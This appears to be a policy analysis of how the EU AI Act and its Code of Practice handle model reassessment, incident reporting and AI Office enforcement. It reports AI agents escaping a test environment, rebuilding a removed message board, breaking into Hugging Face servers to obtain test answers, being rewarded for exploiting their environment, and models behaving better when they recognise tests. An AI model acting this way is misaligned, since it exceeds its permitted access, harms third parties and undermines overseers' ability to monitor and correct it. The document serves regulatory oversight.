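The developer makes the initial decision about whether a change is material, and the Code does not define "material". Suppose ten successive updates each raise a model's score on hacking tasks by two percentage points, taking it from 20% to 40%. If the developer compares each version only with the one before, it may never find a material change. It should compare each version with the one in its last Model Report, since it needs to determine whether that report's justification still holds.

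It is also hard for outsiders to check a developer's decision that no material change has occurred. The developer sends the AI Office an updated report with a changelog if it finds a material change, but otherwise sends nothing until the next six-monthly report, if one is due.

GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* similarly finds that regulators have limited insight into how providers monitor, escalate and respond to new findings about biological risk before and after release. It recommends set procedures for escalation after release and a specific response for each capability threshold. For example, a developer could commit to start a full assessment whenever its model's score on a biology test rises by ten points. Such a rule would sometimes cause unnecessary work, but it would be much harder to bend under commercial pressure than a general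 promise to act on material changes.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, objects more broadly that providers do not have to disclose their positions on what counts as safe, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without prescribing them. Her objection is somewhat overstated for signatories, which must justify their acceptance criteria to the AI Office and keep a record of key decisions that it can request. It is more convincing for decisions not to reassess, because the AI Office cannot request the record of a decision it does not know about. Providers could close much of this gap by sending the AI Office a short note whenever they consider one of the five grounds and reject it.

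### On sale during the reassessment

Under Measure 4.2, a developer must restrict or withdraw a model only if it finds the risks unacceptable or can reasonably foresee that it soon will. A ground for reassessment does not by itself trigger this duty, and the earlier finding that the risks were acceptable stands until the developer reaches one of those conclusions.

Withdrawing a model at the first sign of trouble would be disruptive because hundreds of products may depend on it, and many alarms are false. Developers would also have a reason to avoid looking for problems if every discovery meant an immediate halt to sales.

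But the model can exceed its instructions many times during the delay. Suppose customers of the model in the timeline start 50,000 unsupervised runs a week, or 450,000 over the nine weeks between the study and the restriction. If the 6% rate holds in real use, the model exceeds its instructions in 27,000 of those runs, compared with 4,500 at the rate the developer originally reported.

The Code's reasoning also supports earlier action. Once a developer has reasonable grounds to believe its justification has failed, it has much less basis for the finding that allows it to keep the model on sale. The developer in the timeline could have blocked unsupervised use in December, kept the rest of the service running and lifted the block if its own tests had contradicted the study. The Code allows this but does not clearly require it.

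Temporary restrictions are of little use once anyone can download the model. The developer can remove the files from its website and warn users, but it cannot recall downloaded copies or add safeguards to them, so the assessment before release is the last one that can reliably keep a dangerous version out of circulation. Reassessment may still help others defend themselves and prevent the same mistake in the next release.

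## How monitoring and incident reports bring problems to light

A developer can reopen its assessment only after it learns that something may be wrong. It may learn this by monitoring its model after release, or from outsiders such as customers, researchers and victims. If the problem amounts to a serious incident, the developer must also report it to the AI Office. As of July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). The EU's requirement had its first serious test in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers.

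### What developers have to monitor

Measure 3.5 of the Code requires signatories to gather information about a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances and effects from release until retirement. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of the text, lists eleven example methods that signatories must take into account. Several rely on reports from people, through user feedback, anonymous reporting channels or bug bounties (rewards for finding flaws). A developer can also search public forums, software repositories and known malware for signs of its model. The developer itself often holds the most revealing data, such as logs of what users ask and the chain of thought hidden from them.

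Collecting this data is much easier than finding the few records that matter. Suppose an automated monitor reads a million runs, of which 100 involve an attempted break-in. If the monitor catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, it raises about 5,090 alarms, and only 90 of them are real. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an analysis for the think tank CEP, argues that this problem has to be solved before oversight can rely on reading models' reasoning, and that nobody has solved it yet.

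### When someone else runs the model

A developer that sells its own chatbot or agent must monitor the model inside that product. The Code has no matching rule for products that other companies run, where the developer usually sees much less.

The five criminals in the hospital scenario would leave different traces depending on how they got the model. If they paid for the developer's API, the developer would have their requests in its logs and could look for links between their accounts. If they rented the model through a cloud platform, the platform would hold the logs, and the developer would see only what its contract with the platform allowed. If they downloaded the weights and ran the model on their own computers, the developer would have no logs and might hear of the attack only from the police or the news.

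Measure 9.1 partly makes up for this. Signatories must review sources such as police and media reports, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell customers and users about any direct channels for reporting incidents to the signatory or to the authorities. This helps only if the victim can tell which model was involved, which is often hard from the outside.

### Access for outside evaluators

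Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, to its chain of thought, and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories choose the evaluators using criteria that they must publish. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a workshop the AI Office held on how qualified and independent evaluators should be. Signatories do not have to give this access for a model that counts as similarly safe or safer for the risk in question.

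The developer may not train its models on the evaluators' tests without permission. It also may not retaliate against evaluators for their testing or for what they publish, whether through lawsuits or technical measures such as closing their accounts. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's disclosure procedure, which can delay publication by at most 30 business days, except in unusual cases such as when publication would materially increase the risk. These terms are a considerable improvement on the agreements OpenAI used for GPT-5 Thinking, which required evaluators to get its approval to publish pre-release findings.

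However, this measure gives evaluators access only to models on the market, not to a more capable model that the developer keeps for itself. The protection from retaliation also covers only independent external evaluators, and a researcher who infers a model's behaviour from traces on the internet may not count as one.

### Deadlines and contents of an incident report

Article 55(1)(c) of the Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Reports go to the AI Office and, as appropriate, to national authorities. Commitment 9 of the Code specifies this time limit in days, counted from when the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement in the incident.

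| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

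To file a report, the signatory needs only a reasonable suspicion that its model caused the harm. The initial report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, the signatory's response, and any action it recommends to the authorities. A root cause analysis can come later, and must describe the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed.

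Suppose an attack on 3 March 2027 permanently disables a hospital's systems, and on 20 March the police tell the developer that the attackers used its model. If this is a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the initial report is due by 22 March. If it is only a serious cybersecurity breach, the report is due by 25 March. Until the incident is resolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks, so if the first report is sent on 22 March, the next is due by 19 April. The incident is resolved when the developer has repaired the harm where possible and dealt with the related systemic risks. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution, so if the incident is resolved on 15 June, the deadline is 14 August.

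The developer in this example meets every deadline even though the AI Office hears nothing for almost three weeks after the attack. The deadlines run from when the developer becomes aware of the attack, so poor monitoring postpones them. The duty to monitor should limit this, but proving that a company should have noticed an attack is much harder than proving that it missed a deadline.

A developer does not have to report a near miss on its own. It must include data on near misses in a serious incident report if they are probably connected to the incident, and a near miss can be a ground for updating the Model Report. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act does not mention near misses. The AI Office may therefore first learn of a near miss months later, from a report the developer wrote after its own reassessment.

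### Incidents of systems, not models

DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident, which is in Article 3(49). It covers any "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads, even indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm: death or serious damage to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

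This definition suits the job-screening vendor, which sells a system, but is awkward for the developer of the underlying model, which must report serious incidents even if it provides no system. Under the Code, the test is whether the model's involvement led to the harm, whoever ran the system. That works well for the hospital attack, where an AI agent built on the model did the damage.

Incident reporting works less well for stolen weights, because no system has malfunctioned and nobody has been hurt yet. The Code gives signatories five days to report such a theft, but it also gives the Act's definitions precedence over any competing interpretation. A signatory could therefore argue that the theft alone is not a serious incident under the Act, although this reading would defeat the purpose of an early warning.

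DLA Piper notes that many of the definition's terms are vague or undefined, which industry has criticised. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* announces draft guidance on Article 73, which sets out the separate reporting duty for high-risk systems. The Commission has also published a template for incidents involving systemic-risk models, but providers cannot determine from a form which events they have to report.

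### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills in what it believed was a closed environment. The agents in the test ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model, which did most of the work. They escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to get the answers to the test.

OpenAI had seen warning signs well before this. In late May, an internal team noticed that models were reaching the open internet, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), which summarises the company's technical report. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised another alert. Staff traced it to agents coordinating through an improvised message board and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. Küsters, citing an August talk by OpenAI staff,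 adds that the company at one point removed the message board, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days.

In July, AI agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. On 16 July, it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had told law enforcement, but did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as the source, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports.

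On 31 July, a Commission official said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before these became public (*EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*). Anthropic's model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* confirms that OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office.

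The official gave no date. Since Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July, "before" probably means before OpenAI's role became public on 21 July. OpenAI has not said publicly exactly when it realised its agents were responsible, so outsiders cannot check whether it met the Code's five-day deadline. The reporting duty already applied, but the Commission gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August. It sent its first formal information requests later that month.

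The technical report followed on 26 August. OpenAI concluded that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. A root cause analysis should produce findings like this, which matters beyond this incident because other models that OpenAI trained in the same way may have learned to do the same.

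### Whether OpenAI owed a report

Küsters argues that the break-in probably falls outside the reporting rules. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. The model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal, so on this view OpenAI did more than the law required. Küsters considers this a serious gap, because the most demanding tests of dangerous capabilities take place before release. In aviation, independent investigators also examine accidents on test flights.

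Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI's incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. One reason to treat it as reportable is that it involved GPT-5.6 Sol. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out that this model is a released product, available in Europe, whose provider must report serious incidents. A later escape involving only unreleased models would lack that connection to the market. DW reports that OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 in July, so even this model was not yet on sale when staff saw the warnings in May and June.

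The Commission's argument is broader. An official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article, adds that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus leaving a laboratory. Hugging Face operates worldwide, and the incident affected customers in the EU.

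Barry Scannell, the William Fry partner who criticised the rules on high-risk systems, disagrees. He told Euronews that the Act clearly does not cover development and testing, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaping agent had been put into service. The Act's wording supports him, because Article 3(11) defines putting into service as supplying a system for first use "for its intended purpose", and nobody intended these agents to break into another company. The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act also defines such testing as testing a system for its intended purpose.

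The Commission's comparison is a good reason to have such a rule, but a weaker reason to think the Act already contains one. An effect on the EU market helps show that a risk is systemic, but it does not show that the provider placed the model on that market. The Commission has a stronger case if it relies on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Models that never leave the company

The same doubt applies when a developer uses a model in its daily work and no test goes wrong. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, and a developer could keep a model to itself permanently, for example to write code or train its successors. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, calls the Act's coverage of such models an open question. California's frontier model law, by comparison, expressly covers risks from internal use.

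Pistillo finds four ways the Act could apply to an AI system. A developer may put the system into service by supplying it for its own use in the EU, or may place it on the market. The Act also covers deployers located in the EU and systems whose output is used there. If OpenAI's staff in Dublin relied on an internal agent, the putting-into-service ground might apply. That ground would be harder to apply to an agent that ran only in California.

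These routes concern systems, but the duties in Chapter V fall on providers of models. For models, Article 2(1) mentions only placing on the market. Recital 97 exempts some purely internal uses but adds that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant obligations. That is strong evidence of what the legislators wanted, though a recital cannot create a duty that the articles leave out.

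Article 2(6), however, excludes models and systems that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development, and Article 2(8) excludes testing before release. Pistillo reconciles the provisions by reading the Act to cover internal deployment unless it serves only scientific research, and to exclude research and testing before that deployment. On this reading, the Act's coverage of the unreleased model depends largely on whether OpenAI's staff were already using it for other work when the evaluation began.

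This is a sensible place to draw the line, since a model that runs part of a company's operations can do damage whether or not anyone can buy it. But it would not cover early tests, which may be the first time anyone sees what a new model can do. If the developer later releases the model, its Model Report must include all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, but the AI Office may receive no Model Report if the model is never released.

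### The RubyGems incident

In September 2026, independent security researchers revealed that in May, OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. The researchers said the agents had also tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts to exploit flaws.

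A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not submitted a formal incident report. The lack of a report does not prove that OpenAI broke the law. If OpenAI's account is right, none of the harms in Article 3(49) occurred and it had nothing to report. If the researchers are right but the attempts failed, the event was probably a near miss, which the Code does not require companies to report separately. Only a successful and serious breach would clearly have started the five-day reporting period. The doubts about whether the Act covers testing might also apply here.

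Most of the evidence that would distinguish these cases is in OpenAI's records. A regulator that receives no report has to use what outsiders have reconstructed to decide whether to ask for those records.

OpenAI's agents had also taken over a little-used German-language wiki as a message board. Hennis wrote on 8 September that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report about the takeover, but Euractiv reported ten days later that OpenAI had not. Hennis is more convincing on the law. The takeover fits the definition of a serious incident poorly, because nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and no published account pointed to a breach of fundamental-rights obligations. Euractiv infers from the three cases that OpenAI may interpret its reporting duty fairly narrowly.

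### Evidence against one's own assessment

A provider that reports an incident gives the AI Office a reason to doubt the provider's own finding that its risks were acceptable. The provider may also have to repeat the assessment. To make reporting easier, the Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may help when an event is ambiguous, but the provider still faces extra work, publicity and possibly a restriction on its product.

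OpenAI's conduct partly supports both sides of the argument about trusting providers. It told the Commission about the Hugging Face attack before the Commission could fine it, and later published findings that reflected badly on its staff and training. In September, it disclosed further cases and announced an internal framework for reporting incidents faster. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack and gone to the police by the time OpenAI publicly named its models. The public learned of the RubyGems incident from outsiders, about four months after it happened.

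Küsters writes that everything the public knows about the Hugging Face incident depends on two companies' willingness to disclose it. The victim, Hugging Face, was more forthcoming at first, as the title of Fortune's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) suggests. A victim with less technical skill might never have noticed the agents, or might have blamed ordinary criminals. According to Bot Mutiny, the Act's scientific panel has also raised the concern that many incidents go unreported.

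Better monitoring alone would not have solved the problem. The June alert reached OpenAI's staff, who judged that the test could continue. They may have had reasons that seemed good at the time, but nobody outside the company could question them. Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report after such escapes.

Some remedies are fairly modest. The chairs who drafted the Safety and Security chapter asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated channel for whistleblowers, including anonymous ones, so that an engineer who disagreed with a decision like the one in June could contact the regulator directly. Küsters wants the Commission to use the Code, guidance or a separate mechanism to clarify how providers should report incidents from testing before release. It would be most useful to also require a short notice to the AI Office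 whenever a model leaves its test environment without permission, whether or not it causes harm. The AI Office would receive many trivial notices, but in this case it could have learned of the escapes in late May, several weeks before the agents reached Hugging Face.

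## What the AI Office can demand and what signing the Code changes

Since August 2026, the AI Office has been able to require a developer to answer its questions, even if the developer sees no reason to reopen its own assessment. The European Commission's online edition of the Act sets out the Office's powers, each with its own conditions, in *Article 90*, *Article 91*, *Article 92*, *Article 93* and *Article 101*.

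| Power | Condition for using it |
|---|---|
| Alert from the scientific panel (Article 90) | The panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the criteria for systemic risk |
| Request for information (Article 91) | None for documents the provider must already keep; anything else must be necessary to assess compliance |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | The AI Office has consulted the AI Board, and either its information requests have not produced enough or it is investigating systemic risks |
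| Order to mitigate a risk (Article 93) | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk |
| Order to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93) | The measure is necessary and appropriate |
| Fine (Article 101) | The provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently, and has had a chance to answer preliminary findings |

The AI Board consists of representatives of the member states. It has to be consulted before an evaluation but has no veto.

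### How outsiders can prompt an evaluation

Nobody outside the Commission can force it to evaluate a model, though the scientific panel comes closest. The panel's 60 independent experts took up their posts in June 2026 and can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if a simple majority agrees, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The alert must describe the facts and give reasons, but the panel needs only grounds for suspicion.

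The AI Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to process it, under the rule reproduced in Springlex's *Article 19 Handling of qualified alerts* (2025). It must decide whether to use its powers or close the alert, so an alert does not guarantee an evaluation. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider if a third of the panel's members support doing so, but the AI Office may refuse.

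Other parties have weaker powers. National market surveillance authorities can ask the Commission to act when this is necessary and proportionate to help them do their own work, according to Springlex's *Article 88 Enforcement of the obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). Downstream providers can complain about any breach of Articles 53 to 55, so a job-screening vendor could complain about a developer's risk assessment as well as missing documentation. The AI Office has also opened the kind of whistleblower channel that the chairs of the Safety and Security chapter had asked for, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

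The panel held a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about loss-of-control incidents, the difficulty of monitoring new models, and AI that improves itself. A meeting does not start the two-week period, and the European Commission's page on the panel mentions this meeting but no qualified alert.

### Questions first, then access to the model

The Commission can request a provider's documentation without suspecting any wrongdoing. It must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, list the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider can let its lawyers reply but remains responsible for what they say.

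Article 101 also allows a fine for not answering at all. In practice, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can send a second request first, and the company risks a fine for not answering only after that.

If the answers are not enough, the AI Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, allows the Office to ask for access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. The Office can also ask to inspect and change the model's internal state while using it. Its access can match or exceed that of the provider's own employees, and the provider may not impose limits that materially impede the evaluation.

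That matters because a model may behave better when it recognises a test, and this behaviour is hard to detect through an API alone. The Commission can also order the provider to switch off any logging that would record the tests, because the provider could otherwise learn the questions and prepare the next version for them.

Finding suitable experts may be harder than getting access. When the Commission judges experts' independence, it must consider any contracts they have had with the provider concerned, or with any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. A contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, which helps because much of the experience in testing advanced models comes from working with the companies that make them. The Commission can draw on a standing list of experts or appoint members of the scientific panel directly, and a provider can object if it thinks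 an expert is not independent.

### Orders to change or remove a model

Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures from a provider, but these are effectively orders because the Commission can fine a provider that ignores them. The provider can avoid an order by offering to reduce the risk during a structured dialogue, a formal round of talks with the AI Office. The Commission can then make that offer binding and close the matter.

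One part of Article 93 lets the Commission order a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and representatives in the EU. Oddly, it omits Article 55, which includes the duty to report serious incidents. If a provider failed to report one, the Commission could demand the facts under Article 91 or impose a fine, but it could not use this part of Article 93 to order the provider to file the report.

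It is also odd that the strongest measure has the fewest written conditions. Read literally, the Act requires an evaluation before the Commission can order better filters, but not before it can order a recall. A court would probably still expect strong evidence for a recall, since EU law requires measures to be proportionate.

The procedural regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the law. This power is sensible because a full evaluation could take months. But the Commission adopted the regulation to set out "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and fines, and Articles 92, 93 and 101 of the Act do not mention interim measures. A provider that received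 such an order could reasonably argue that the Commission had given itself this power without authority from the legislators.

### How fines work

The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit therefore applies to providers with turnover above €500 million. The maximum is €1.2 billion for a company with €40 billion in turnover and €15 million, or three-quarters of turnover, for a start-up with €20 million, although the Commission must keep any fine proportionate.

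The Commission can fine a provider for breaking the Act, mishandling a request for information, refusing access to a model or ignoring an order under Article 93. It first has to send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of no more than 50 pages plus annexes. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. If the conduct is continuing, the five years start when the conduct ends. Each formal step in an investigation restarts the period, up to a limit of ten years in most cases. The Hugging Face break-in happened in July 2026, before Article 101 applied, so OpenAI would surely contest any fine for what it did that month. The Commission could more easily pursue OpenAI for failing to reassess its models afterwards.

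### What the Code proves

Under Article 53(4), providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published. Only the standard creates a presumption of conformity, and only for the duties it covers. Article 55(2) applies the same rule to the duties for systemic-risk models. Some commentary wrongly describes the Code as giving signatories this presumption.

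A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request. If a provider follows one, the regulator must presume that the provider complies unless it finds evidence to the contrary. A provider that follows the Code instead presents its Framework and Model Reports as evidence, and the AI Office judges whether they are good enough. The Code states that adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance".

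Following the Code is better evidence of compliance than most companies could produce on their own. The Commission and the AI Board assessed the Code as adequate in August 2025, so a signatory has to show only that it has followed the Code's methods, not that they are the right ones.

OpenAI's public framework lacks the risk tiers that the Code requires for harmful manipulation. The Commission could not fine OpenAI simply for departing from the Code, because the Code is voluntary and fines under Article 101 are for breaches of the Act. But OpenAI could no longer rely on the Code to show compliance on that issue, so it would have to show that its alternative, mostly monitoring after release, satisfies Article 55.

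Signing may also affect the size of a fine. The Commission must take commitments made in a code into account when it sets the amount, but Article 101 doesn't specify whether they should raise or lower it. A provider that kept its commitments and made an honest mistake would presumably pay less, but one that signed and then ignored them probably wouldn't.

### Who signed and who refused

The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. These companies signed all three chapters. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it had to show compliance on transparency and copyright by other means.

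Meta refused to sign. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The first objection is hard to accept, since a company without the Code has less idea of what the AI Office will consider sufficient. The second is stronger, because the Act does not mention 20 business days of testing or a five-day deadline for reporting cyberattacks, and a company may reasonably prefer not to promise more than the law demands.

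Meta did not sign the Code but has the same legal duties as the signatories. Under Article 53(4), a provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing the provider's measures with those in the Code. For example, a non-signatory that allowed itself ten days to report a cyberattack would have to explain why that was "without undue delay". According to the guidelines, non-signatories should also expect more requests for information and access, because the AI Office knows less about how these providers work.

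So refusing to sign gives a company more freedom over its methods, but it may end up measuring itself against the Code anyway.

### Standards and revision

No harmonised standard for general-purpose models appears to be available yet. The European standards bodies have concentrated on high-risk systems, and even those standards are late. In December 2026, Mätzler said providers could either sign the Code or comply with its three chapters in another way, and did not mention a standard.

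The Code of July 2025 also appears to be the current version. Article 56 tells the AI Office to encourage reviews where appropriate, especially as standards emerge. There is now a good deal to review, including whether providers must report incidents from tests before release. (In August 2026, the Commission published a list of more than 180 organisations that had signed a code of practice, but that was a different one, on labelling AI-generated content.)

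The lack of a standard is not necessarily bad for safety. The Code can call for the best available tests. A standard that fixed those tests in 2026 could still give providers a presumption of conformity in 2028, even if the tests no longer worked. Providers would gain certainty, but the AI Office would find it harder to ask for more.

### The first requests for information

The Commission began using its powers three weeks after it received them. Mätzler dates the first formal requests to Monday 24 August, which fits Euractiv's report on 26 August that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week. Some accounts say 29 August, but that cannot be right because it is later than Euractiv's report.

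In its requests, the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models about security, including how they would stop people or AI from stealing a model. It also asked what access they gave outside evaluators, what they did with outside safety advice, and how they monitored their models after release. It asked more than 30 companies about copyright. According to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, these companies had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

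It is less clear which companies received the security questions. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not written to every provider because it was already in close contact with some. Cornelißen (2026) adds in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, citing Agence Europe, that the requests went mainly to companies without such contact, and that the Commission did not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one. The Commission may therefore have left the two companies whose agents had just broken into other organisations out of the first round. Informal talks can be quicker than formal letters, but a company faces no fine for giving an incomplete answer in them.

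### The mention of recall and the questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission hardened its tone at a press briefing on 11 September. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen considers it new for the Commission to mention recall publicly in connection with specific incidents, but thinks an actual recall is unlikely.

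Regnier also said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to specify precisely the measures a company planned to take. According to Cornelißen, the Commission had confirmed to Reuters on 7 September that OpenAI had filed a report about the wiki its agents took over. This supports Hennis's account over Euractiv's later one, since the Commission would know what it had received.

dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that in October the Commission formally demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after several cyberattacks by AI systems that were out of control. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reported that the AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered to be insufficient.

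This step was necessary if the AI Office wants to evaluate the companies' compliance. Article 92 allows such an evaluation only when information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, and documents a company volunteered do not count. The AI Office could skip this step if it were investigating systemic risks instead, but it might then have to defend its view that the Act covers models still in testing.

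In November, the Commission asked both companies for more information, according to a report by the news outlet Rapporteur summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It asked how many incidents there were, where in the EU they had effects, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessments and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. That question matters beyond these incidents because much of what developers promise in their Model Reports depends on being able to monitor their models.

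Four months after the powers took effect, questions and warnings have been published, but no evaluation, order or fine has been announced. Euronews calls the matter an investigation, but the Commission must separately open formal proceedings before it can impose a fine. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has been testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra since September, according to Cornelißen. The tests may produce useful evidence, but they are not an evaluation under Article 92, which is the AI Office's responsibility.

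### Whether 36 people are enough

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain considers the projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The gap is large, though the two figures may not count the same jobs.

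The AI Office can bring in outside experts, and it has appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as lead scientific adviser. Outside experts help more with testing than with the rest of the work, which includes reading the Model Reports, comparing them with the incident reports and noticing what is missing. Those tasks are hard to hand to a part-time adviser.

Critics also want faster action. Pour Demain, two other organisations, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell wrote an open letter, summarised by Uuk, urging EU leaders to ensure that the Commission follows its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market and fines. They noted that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and asked for the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

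The Commission denies that the rules are going unenforced. Regnier said the Act was "fully enforced", and Virkkunen said in October that the AI Office had started enforcing the rules and stood ready to take "all necessary steps". Four months is a short time to question dozens of companies, and if the AI Office rushed an order and a court later annulled it, the office would be weaker for years.

The critics' point about checking claims is stronger than their point about speed. A developer can answer every question on time and still be honestly mistaken about its model, and more questions will not reveal the mistake. After two rounds of questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI Office may have enough grounds to ask for access to their models. It would first have to consult the AI Board, which is due to meet next in early March 2027, although Article 92 does not require it to wait for a meeting.
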